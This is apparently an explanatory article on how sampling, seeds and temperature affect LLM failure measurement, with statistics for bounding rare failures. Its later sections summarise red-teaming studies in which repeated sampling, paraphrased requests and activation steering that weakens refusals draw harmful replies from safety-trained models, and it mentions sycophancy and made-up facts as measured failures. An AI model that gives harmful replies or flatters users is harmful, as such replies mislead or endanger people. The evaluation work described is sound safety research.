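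The mode described in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* is still in beta, and its developers have verified it only on certain models. The mode in SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* is off by default. Neither makes results match across different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes making them match by using only arithmetic operations that every GPU rounds the same way.

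Developers often can't set the temperature of hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens), and some values cause an error. For the previous version, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, temperature must be 1 or unset, and top-p must be 0.99 or unset. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepted only the default temperature of 1. Support varies between models from the same company.

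Some services accept the temperature setting but ignore it without returning an error. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite do this, according to Vincent Schmalbach's July 2026 post on Google's migration guide. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, does the same in the case covered by its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer who compared temperature 0 with temperature 1 on such a service would be running the same test twice, and might conclude that temperature has no effect on the failure. She can check by asking the model twenty times, at temperature 0, for a random number between 1 and 1,000. If the answers are spread across the range, the service is probably ignoring her setting.

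When the temperature is fixed, she can't run a greedy test or compare temperatures. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests in which the developer writes the start of the reply, so she can't cut a bad reply just before the error and sample new endings. She can still send the same prompt many times, count the failures and measure how much the answers agree. This directly measures the failure rate for her customers, because they get the same setting. Some services also report token probabilities, which OpenAI lists as an optional output of its Responses interface. For the other tests she needs an open model, and the results may not apply to the hosted model.

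### A seed repeats one draw

A seed is a number from which software generates its random draws. With the same seed, prompt and probabilities, the software repeats the same draws on every run, even at temperature 0.7. Fixing the seed alone doesn't guarantee the same output, because rounding can change the probabilities. In Aboulalaâ's picture of a dart thrown at a line, the seed fixes where the dart lands, but rounding can move the boundary between two tokens to the other side of that point. Combining a seed with batch-invariant software removes this problem on a given type of GPU.

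Replaying a draw with the same seed doesn't show how probable its output was. Suppose the developer tests version C of the assistant, which invents a 90-day rule in 0.2% of replies, and seed 42 produces the invented rule. She can replay that seed 1,000 times and get the invented rule every time, but the failure rate is still 0.2%, and she learns no more about it than she would from a single draw.

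In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses seed 42 for every request that doesn't specify one. So a developer who sends the same prompt 1,000 times without setting seeds will get 1,000 copies of one reply and measure a failure rate of 0% or 100%.

The table shows what she should expect from 1,000 requests to version B, which invents the rule 20% of the time.

| Software | Same seed for every request | A different seed for each request |
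|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One reply, perhaps with a few variants caused by rounding | About 200 invented rules, with some changes if she repeats the test |
| Batch-invariant | One reply, 1,000 times | About 200 invented rules, and the same ones if she repeats the test |

Only the right-hand column estimates the failure rate. The choice of software decides whether she can reproduce the individual replies.

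### The dispute over deterministic evaluation

Thinking Machines Lab regards differences between identical runs as bugs that engineers should trace and fix. Its case is strongest for debugging. If a developer changes a line of the prompt and gets a different reply, she needs to know whether the new line or a busier server caused the difference. A scientist trying to repeat a published result has the same problem.

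Thinking Machines Lab also bases an argument on reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs. One program usually generates the outputs and another calculates the updates, so if the two round differently, the training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In the company's experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched exactly, and also when a standard statistical correction was used instead.

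By contrast, *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model defines a distribution over outputs, and that testing one fixed output per prompt hides both its abilities and its dangers. The paper is right that one safe greedy reply does not rule out harmful ones. Even 1,000 identical greedy replies would not rule them out, because they are all the same text.

Their numbers are weaker evidence. They list the success rates of attempts to get harmful replies from seven models, in results they describe as simulations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the rate is 3% under greedy decoding and 28% with sampling. But the greedy rate is based on one reply per attack, while the sampled rate counts an attack as successful if any of eight replies is harmful. A rate of 28% in eight tries is compatible with an average of only 3.5% per reply, barely above the greedy rate. The comparison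 shows how much asking again increases the risk, but it doesn't establish that a single sampled reply is more dangerous than a greedy one.

Joshi and colleagues' test of 17 models on reworded language tasks has a similar problem. Accuracy held up better with sampling than with greedy decoding, but they compared one greedy answer with the majority vote of ten sampled answers, so voting may account for much of the gain.

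A larger problem with these objections is that they treat greedy decoding and deterministic software as the same thing. Greedy decoding selects one text from the distribution, while batch-invariant software only makes the calculation repeatable and works just as well with sampling. The objections apply to testing a single output, whether or not it is reproducible.

The two sides are closer in practice than a reader would guess from the paper's title. Joshi and colleagues accept exact repeatability for debugging, audits and some reinforcement learning, and they recommend fixed seeds for evaluations that draw many samples. The shop's developer can follow both sides' advice by running the question with seeds 1 to 1,000 on batch-invariant software. She can then estimate the failure rate, and a colleague can reproduce every reply. She should choose the seeds before she sees any results, since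 anyone who tries enough seeds can find a set with no failures.

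## How many samples reveal a failure that greedy decoding hides?

A developer needs more samples to find a rarer failure. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs about three divided by the failure rate. That is roughly 15 samples for a failure in one reply out of five, and 1,500 for one in 500. Some of the clearest evidence that greedy decoding misses such failures comes from research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget things such as private data or a copyrighted book.

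### Forgotten answers that come back

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking about the forgotten material at temperature 0, and count the method as a success if the reply doesn't contain the answer. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed testing the output distribution instead, and described their framework as the first formal one to do so.

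In one test, researchers used a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword of the correct answer. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. Sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%, meaning the test could not rule out a rate that high. The observed rates were lower than the bounds. With 1,024 samples, the number the researchers used in other tests, about 86 leaks (8.4%) would be enough to raise a 95% upper bound to 10%.

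The same group drew 1,024 replies to a single question from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Some unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but substantially different distributions of replies. The group also gave three models a harmful request. For each model, the 1,024 sampled replies were more toxic on average than the greedy reply.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks accumulate as the number of draws grows. They drew 200 replies to each question and estimated how much the most revealing of k replies would give away. If a judge labels each reply simply as a leak or not, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k replies leaks. With n replies, of which c leak, the estimate is

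leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no leak. If one of four replies leaks and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the leak, so the estimate is 50%. The estimate is unbiased, and it varies less than drawing only k replies and checking them, because it uses all n.

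Some judges give graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply. Leak@k is then the expected highest score among k replies. The researchers sort the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, set s₀ to 0, and calculate

leak@k = Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) × (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

Each term is the difference between two consecutive scores, multiplied by the chance that a group of k replies includes one scoring at least sⱼ.

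The table gives some of the TOFU results, averaged over 400 questions about the authors the models were supposed to forget. The models sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
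| Trained without the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The model in the last row had never seen the forgotten authors, so it could only guess, yet its leak@128 was 62.2%. With 128 attempts, a model will often guess the right genre or profession for an invented author. NPO scored 12 points above this control, which suggests that some knowledge survived, while BLUR-NPO scored below it. A high leak@128 on this benchmark is therefore not enough on its own to support Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models truly forget.

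The same problem affects their most striking example, from a benchmark of BBC news articles. The question is which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to Hel, and the answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, the model treated with NPO wrote an unrelated sentence about debris, but when the researchers sampled 64 replies at temperature 0.2, the most revealing one began with "669". Models treated with two other methods also produced the number, but so did the control model, which had never seen the article. Since the question mentions 666, a model could plausibly guess 669 in 64 attempts.

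A leak can depend on one unlikely token near its start. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland and drew 500 replies at temperature 1. Two of them gave the price the model was meant to forget, £45.50. In these replies, the model gave "4" an average probability of 18% after the pound sign, then gave "5" a probability of 64%, and the probability had reached 86% by the last two digits. Greedy decoding never picks the unlikely first digit, so it never reaches the point where the rest of the answer is likely. Two replies are too few to show reliably how large this effect is, though, and many prices end in "50", so the last probabilities may have little to do with the model remembering this price.

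Greedy decoding can give roughly the right average over a benchmark while misrepresenting most of the individual questions. For the model treated with NPO, 19.0% of greedy replies to the TOFU questions leaked, close to the 20.5% of sampled replies that did. The averages were close because two errors almost cancelled out. Questions whose greedy reply didn't leak still leaked in 10.7% of their samples, and questions whose greedy reply leaked did so in only 62.4% of theirs.

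More draws help only if the decoding setting lets the failure through. With top-p at 0.2, leaks on TOFU hardly increased with the number of replies, even at temperature 1. At that setting the software keeps only the most likely token whenever its probability is at least 20%, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. (The next section deals with temperature.)

### How many draws are enough

Setting 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the chance of seeing a failure at least once in n draws, to 95% and solving for n gives the number of draws needed:

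n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 20 draws | Chance in 300 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 3.9% | 45.2% | 1,497 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 29,956 |

In practice the developer knows the count and wants the rate. Scholten and colleagues use the exact binomial bound, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a result with so few failures would have only a 5% chance. After no failures in n draws, the bound u satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so

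u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the shop's developer draws 20 replies and none invents a returns rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%. That rules out version A of the assistant, which invents the rule 45% of the time, and version B, which does so 20% of the time, but it is no evidence against version C, which does so 0.2% of the time. If she draws 300 replies without a failure, the bound falls to 0.99%, and version C is still possible.

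The same reasoning gives a lower bound when failures are common. If ten replies out of ten invent the rule, the lower bound l satisfies l¹⁰ = 0.05, so the failure rate is at least 74.1%. She can call this a modal failure, because no other kind of reply can be as common. About a quarter of the assistant's replies might be correct, so she can't say that it always fails.

For counts in between, with k failures in n draws, the upper bound is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, or BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) in a spreadsheet. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or BETA.INV(0.05, k, n−k+1). The two leaks of the driving-test price in 500 replies give bounds of about 0.07% and 1.25%, so the upper bound is almost 18 times the lower.

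These bounds hold only if the draws are independent and the developer chooses n in advance. If she keeps sampling until she sees a failure and then estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of draws, she will overestimate it on average. For version C, this estimate averages 1.2%, six times the true rate.

These bounds also apply to one prompt at a time. If she tests 100 prompts, up to five of the 95% bounds will be wrong on average. To be 95% sure that all 100 are right, she can divide the 5% chance of error by 100, which allows 0.05% for each prompt. No failures in 300 draws then gives a bound of 2.5% for each prompt instead of 1%. Pooling attempts on different prompts into one count causes a separate problem, because attempts at the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The section on agreement between samples covers this problem.

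### Ten thousand draws per request

Angell and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark to five open models with safety training. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, a trick for getting around that training. For each request, they collected one greedy reply and 10,000 replies at temperature 1, and a judge model labelled every reply. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one reply labelled harmful.

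| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can change with the number of draws. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 draws per request it had given them to more.

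The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, not the share of replies that were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% means that about 232 of the 313 requests produced a harmful reply at least once in 10,000 attempts each. If each of those 232 had produced exactly one, the model would have given 232 harmful replies out of 3.13 million, or about one in 13,500. The true rate may be much higher, because some requests probably produced many harmful replies, but the 74.0% would be the same. As in Joshi and colleagues' comparison, the gap between the columns reflects the number of attempts, not a greater danger in each sampled reply.

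### What a judge's rare mistakes do to the count

With so many draws, even a very accurate judge can create failures that never happened. Imagine a judge that wrongly labels one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful. Over 10,000 safe replies to one request, the chance of at least one false label is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 63%

A model that never wrote anything harmful would then appear to fail on 63% of the requests, almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

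The judge's error rate can't be that high for some of the models. If the judge made mistakes this often on Olmo-3-7B's replies, at least 63% of the requests should have a harmful label, but only 17.9% do. If mistakes are equally likely on every request, the judge's false-positive rate for this model is at most about 2 in 100,000. Even at that rate, false labels could account for Olmo-3-7B's entire result.

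If the same rate applied to the other models, removing the expected false labels would lower Phi-4's share from 27.1% to about 11%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 63.9% to 56% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.0% to 68%. The Llama and Qwen models would still show large increases, but Phi-4's increase would shrink by more than half. Even this correction would be too small if some models' replies are harder to label. A long, cautious explanation gives the judge more chances to make a mistake than a one-sentence refusal does.

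Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT's judge, a fine-tuned version of Google's small Gemma-2B model. It gives each reply one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 or more as harmful. One of their examples, a reply that offered "general information" on how people make fake passports and warned that doing so is illegal, scored exactly 0.75. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes that could affect their estimates, but they don't correct for them. A judge can also miss harmful replies, which would make the true counts higher.

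Showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 safe replies without a single false label, by the rule of three (three divided by the rate). Checking the replies that the judge flagged is often easier. If each of Olmo-3-7B's 56 affected requests had one flagged reply, a person could read all 56 in an afternoon. This removes false positives, but it can't find harmful replies that the judge missed.

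Leak@k has the same weakness. If a judge wrongly flags one of 200 replies to a question, the estimated leak@128 for that question rises from 0% to 64%. If the judge had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a model that never leaks would get an average estimated leak@128 of 47%.

### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Seeing a failure once shows that it can happen, but measuring its rate takes many more draws. The relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. If the failure occurs in one of every 10,000 draws on average, that means about a million draws.

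Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from a different model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives output y, and q(y | x) the probability under the altered model. Angell and colleagues draw k outputs from the altered model and calculate

estimated r = (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × F(yᵢ)

where F is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, as before. The ratio p/q is the weight of an output. An output that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the target counts as one thousandth of a failure.

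For example, a harmful reply might occur once in 10,000 draws from the target model and once in ten from the altered model. Among 500 draws from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. If each has a weight of 0.001, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the target model's rate. With 500 draws from the target model, the investigator would have only a 5% chance of seeing the failure.

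The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful output that the target can, but it can still be unreliable. If the altered model almost never writes the target's typical harmful reply, most runs will miss that reply and the estimate will be too low, while an occasional run will include it with a very large weight. Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adjusting the target's internal activity to weaken its refusals, and chose the settings that best matched the target's own failures.

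They checked the method against 10,000 direct draws per request. Estimates from 1,000 weighted draws mostly agreed with the direct counts, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws for the same accuracy. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, although they tested only 20 questions for each.

This check covers only failures that direct sampling can find, because the researchers left out requests that had produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct draws. Yet some of their published estimates are far lower than one in 10,000, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Nobody could confirm such a number by sampling, so it is safer to read it as "too rare to measure".

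Their version of the method also requires access to the model's weights, because it changes the model's internal activity. If the shop's developer rents a hosted model, she can't use the method and has to count failures in repeated samples instead.

### How much rewording moves the estimate

Angell and colleagues reworded 309 requests and found that paraphrases often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. The paraphrase that sharply raised Phi-4's failure rate in the example about xenophobic attitudes fits this pattern.

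For the same question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was 2 in 10,000 with the original wording and 45% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The worst paraphrase is by definition an extreme case, and picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect. But direct sampling confirmed the effect on a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies drawn for each original and 100 for its worst paraphrase.

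| Model | Original wording: at least one harmful reply | Worst paraphrase: at least one harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

An investigator should divide a fixed number of samples among prompts according to what she wants to know. If she wants to explain one customer's bad reply, she should repeat that customer's exact prompt. If she wants to know how often customers in general will see the failure, she will learn more from sampling 1,000 wordings once each than from sampling one wording 1,000 times. She can then resample any wordings that failed.

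### From a small test to heavy use

A deployed model may answer far more prompts than any test contains, and the worst of those prompts will usually have a higher failure rate than any prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much higher by estimating the failure rate of each test prompt and extrapolating from the highest rates.

They found that the logarithm of the highest failure rates often follows a power law in the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose the worst one in 100 prompts fails at a rate of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst one in 1,000 at a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved while the number of prompts has grown tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail at a rate of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 at about 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 prompts in which even the worst fails only about once in 10,000 draws would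 therefore predict that some user will eventually find a prompt that fails one time in ten.

The method fits a straight line to the ten test prompts with the highest failure rates p. The line relates each prompt's score, −log(−log p), to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. Because the fit uses only ten prompts, an unusual test set can skew it.

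The test of the forecasts used 100,000 model-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, sent to Claude models from 2024. Forecasts made from only 900 requests came within a factor of ten of the highest rate among 90,000 requests in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts.

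Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any replies, but a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts still worked fairly well, correctly predicting whether the highest rate would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

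They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets a single reply. If prompt i has failure rate pᵢ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of seeing at least one failure across a large set of prompts can be close to 1 even when no prompt is especially dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each fail on average once in 20,000 draws, and each is sampled once, that chance is 99.3%.

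The forecasts mainly assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones. That would be false if users adapted their prompts to the model's weaknesses. The forecasts also cover at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and a forecast for a service with billions of queries would have to extrapolate much further.

Eshra and colleagues find rare prompts with a different method, which doesn't require knowing each prompt's failure rate. To find prompts that cause runaway replies, they start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest replies. They make small changes to these, accepting only new prompts whose replies are at least as long as the shortest reply among the 100, until they have 1,000 prompts again. Then they repeat the selection. Each round keeps one tenth of the prompts, so if 335 of the 1,000 prompts produce replies over the target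 length after three rounds, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000.

That result is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, with a target of 20,000 tokens. It took 3,700 model calls, and direct sampling would be expected to find only one such reply in that many calls. For GPT-5.4, at its highest effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

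These figures describe strange prompts, each of which the software generates by turning random numbers into 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of them as rates in real use. Unlike the open models, the two commercial models sampled at their default settings, so a long reply from them could be due to the prompt or to an unlucky draw.

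For OpenAI's deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model. Eshra and colleagues say this method starts from realistic prompts but becomes less precise when failures are rare.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at how the released model had behaved. Across several releases, when the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Test prompts chosen because they had caused trouble in the past predicted it correctly in 7 of 13. The typical error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5.

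For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation and took far less compute. This assumption was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation's average score was no better. The simulation was more useful for the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of them.

Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If it wrongly labeled some responses as failures, the forecast and the measured rate would both be too high and could still agree closely.

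OpenAI expects the simulation to measure rates as low as one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the company still relies on prompts designed to provoke them, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often users will encounter it.

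## What does changing the temperature reveal?

A temperature sweep means running the same prompt at several temperatures and counting how often the failure appears at each. Temperature acts on single tokens, while one kind of behaviour usually covers many different texts, so a failure can be modal even if it disappears as the temperature falls, and can come from the tail of the distribution even if it stays or becomes more common. People usually infer the reverse in both cases, because lower temperatures favour likely tokens.

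### Where the usual reading works and where it fails

The reading is correct when everything depends on one token with only two options. Suppose the shop's assistant writes either "30" or "90" at some point, and nothing else in the reply matters. If "90" has probability P at temperature 1, its odds at temperature T are

[P / (1 − P)]^(1/T)

Lowering the temperature makes odds below 1 smaller and odds above 1 larger. Going from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reduces a failure rate of 20% to 5.9% and raises a rate of 60% to 69%. The direction of the change therefore shows whether the model fails more than half the time at T = 1.

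This rule can fail even when there are only three possible first tokens. In the earlier example about worn shoes, the reply starts with "Yes" (0.40), "No" (0.35) or "Not" (0.25), and both "No" and "Not" lead to a refusal.

| Temperature | Accepts the return ("Yes") | Refuses it ("No" or "Not") |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| 0.25 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
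| 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the shop doesn't take back worn shoes, "Yes" is the failure. Customers get it 40% of the time at temperature 1, but it becomes the majority answer below a temperature of about 0.38, so a sweep makes it look modal. If the shop does take them back, the refusals are the failure. They are modal at temperature 1 but disappear as the temperature falls, so a developer who followed the usual reading would dismiss them as rare draws.

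The error can be much larger. Suppose one opening has probability 5% and leads to a failure, while 50 other openings have probability 1.9% each and all lead to correct replies. The failure rate rises to 12% at T = 0.5, 49% at T = 0.25 and 99.7% at T = 0.1.

The failure rate can also rise and then fall as the temperature is lowered. Suppose "Yes" is the failure and has probability 0.30, "No" has 0.35, and 1,000 other openings, all leading to refusals, share the remaining 0.35. The failure rate is 30% at temperature 1, 42% at 0.5, 35% at 0.25 and zero under greedy decoding. Lowering the temperature first removes the rare openings, which gives "Yes" a larger share, and then favours "No" over "Yes". A developer who compared only temperatures 0 and 1 would miss the rise.

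The way an investigator picks failures can also build the expected curve into the result. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers to factual questions in which the model's tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. To find out whether these errors were sampling noise, they took 1,000 of them from two models and drew ten new replies to each question at several temperatures. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same error persisted in 100% of cases at temperature 0, 82.6% at 0.5, 68.4% at 0.7 and 44.1% at 1. (The paper describes these figures sometimes as shares of errors and sometimes as shares of replies.)

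Huang and colleagues conclude that the errors are stable features of the model and not quirks of greedy decoding. But they used greedy decoding to find the errors, so persistence had to be 100% at temperature 0 and could only fall from there. The substantial persistence at temperatures 0.7 and 1 is the evidence that these failures recur. To learn from the shape of the curve, an investigator would have to collect errors at temperature 1 and then lower the temperature.

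### Cooling tokens does not cool whole outputs

Sampling at a low temperature gives a different distribution from raising the probability of each whole output to a power and then rescaling. The two procedures can even move the same behaviour in opposite directions. A low temperature therefore doesn't always favour a model's most likely replies over the rest. Karan and Du (2025) compare the two procedures in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call a version of the belief that it does a common misconception.

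In the A/B tree from the section on greedy decoding, for example, token A (0.6) leads to four texts with probability 0.15 each, and token B (0.4) leads to only one.

| Procedure | Weight of texts starting with A | Weight of the text starting with B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (T = 1) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Token by token, T = 0.5 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Whole outputs, squared | 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.64 |

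Ordinary temperature squares the total probability of everything that can follow A. The whole-output procedure squares the probability of each ending separately and then adds the squares, which gives A less weight because its probability is divided among four texts. According to Karan and Du, whole-output sharpening favours tokens with a few likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

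The difference comes from the rescaling at each step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Write b for 1/T, so that a larger b means a lower temperature. An output y of n tokens then has probability

p(y)^b / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where p(y) is its probability at temperature 1, and Zₜ is the sum of all the next-token probabilities at step t after the software has raised each to the power b. The whole-output procedure divides every output by the same number, but here the divisor depends on the path. In the A/B tree with b = 2, the second step has Z = 1 after B and Z = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 after A. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies each A text by four, which cancels the penalty for having four endings.

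Applying temperature exactly to whole outputs, rather than to each token, would require summing over every possible continuation at each step, as *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains. Karan and Du therefore approximate it. Their method repeatedly regenerates the text from a random point onwards and decides whether to keep the new version, partly by comparing its probability with the old one's. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

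Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% of 500 maths problems correctly with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with whole-output sharpening. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges how helpful the replies are, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 7.05 with ordinary sampling to 5.29 at a low temperature, but rose to 8.59 with whole-output sharpening.

### What the slope of a sweep measures

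Calculus shows what determines how a failure's probability changes during a temperature sweep. In the simplest case, temperature is applied to whole outputs, and each output y has weight p(y)^b. If W_F is the total weight of the failing outputs and W_N is the total weight of all the others, the failure's probability is P = W_F / (W_F + W_N).

As b increases, p(y)^b changes at the rate p(y)^b × ln p(y). Adding this up over the failing outputs and dividing by W_F gives the rate at which ln W_F changes. The result is L_F, the average log-probability of a failing output. In the same way, ln W_N changes at the rate L_N, the average for the other outputs. The log-odds of the failure, ln(P / (1 − P)), are equal to ln W_F − ln W_N, so they change at the rate L_F − L_N. Converting log-odds back to a probability multiplies the rate by P(1 − P):

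dP/db = P(1 − P) × (L_F − L_N)

The size of the two groups affects the curve only through the factor P(1 − P), which is never negative, so it can't determine whether the curve rises or falls. That depends on whether a typical failing output is individually more or less likely than a typical non-failing one. If correct answers come in many wordings, a failure with one standard wording can therefore become more frequent as the temperature falls, even when correct answers are far more common overall.

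In the worn-shoes tree, "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.92, and the refusals average −1.19. The gap is 0.27 and P(1 − P) is 0.24, so the slope with respect to b at temperature 1 is about 0.066. At that slope, halving the temperature (from b = 1 to b = 2) would raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.40 to about 0.466, close to the exact value of 0.464.

Token-by-token temperature follows the same formula with a different score. In place of an output's log-probability, it uses

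S(y) = Σ [ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − mₜ]

where x is the prompt and mₜ is the average log-probability of a token drawn at step t. The slope is then P(1 − P) times the gap between the average scores of failing outputs and other outputs. Each token counts by how likely it is compared with a typical draw at the same step, so an output loses nothing by passing through a step at which the model has many options.

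In the A/B tree, text B has a log-probability of −0.92 and each A text has −1.90, so the whole-output formula gives B a slope of 0.24. The token-level scores are −0.24 for B and +0.16 for the A texts, so B's slope is about −0.10. As the table shows, B becomes more likely when whole outputs are cooled and less likely when tokens are cooled.

Length also matters less under ordinary cooling, for the same reason. Every extra token reduces an output's total probability, so whole-output sharpening tends to favour short replies. Ordinary cooling doesn't favour replies just for being short, because the token-level score of a random draw averages zero whatever its length. Short replies can still become more likely, but only if their tokens are unusually likely for their positions.

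The developer can estimate the slope at temperature 1 without running a sweep. She draws replies at that temperature, labels them, and compares the average scores of the failures and the other replies. She needs the token probabilities at temperature 1, which common software such as vLLM typically reports whatever the sampling temperature, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025). She also needs mₜ, which requires the full list of next-token probabilities, so the calculation is exact only on a model she runs herself. She can also estimate the failure rate directly from the same draws, but not from the slope.

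High temperatures can help a tester find rare failures. If a failure depends on one token with two options, a rate of 0.2% at temperature 1 becomes 4.3% at temperature 2, and she needs about 70 draws instead of 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing it. She shouldn't report the 4.3% as the failure rate at temperature 1, and she generally can't use the two-option formula to convert it back to that rate. Importance sampling can correct for the change in temperature, but with long replies a few draws often have such large weights that the estimate becomes unreliable.

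### Refusals at four temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, using a different seed each time, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if a model's five replies to it at one temperature don't all get the same label.

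| Share of requests that flip | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
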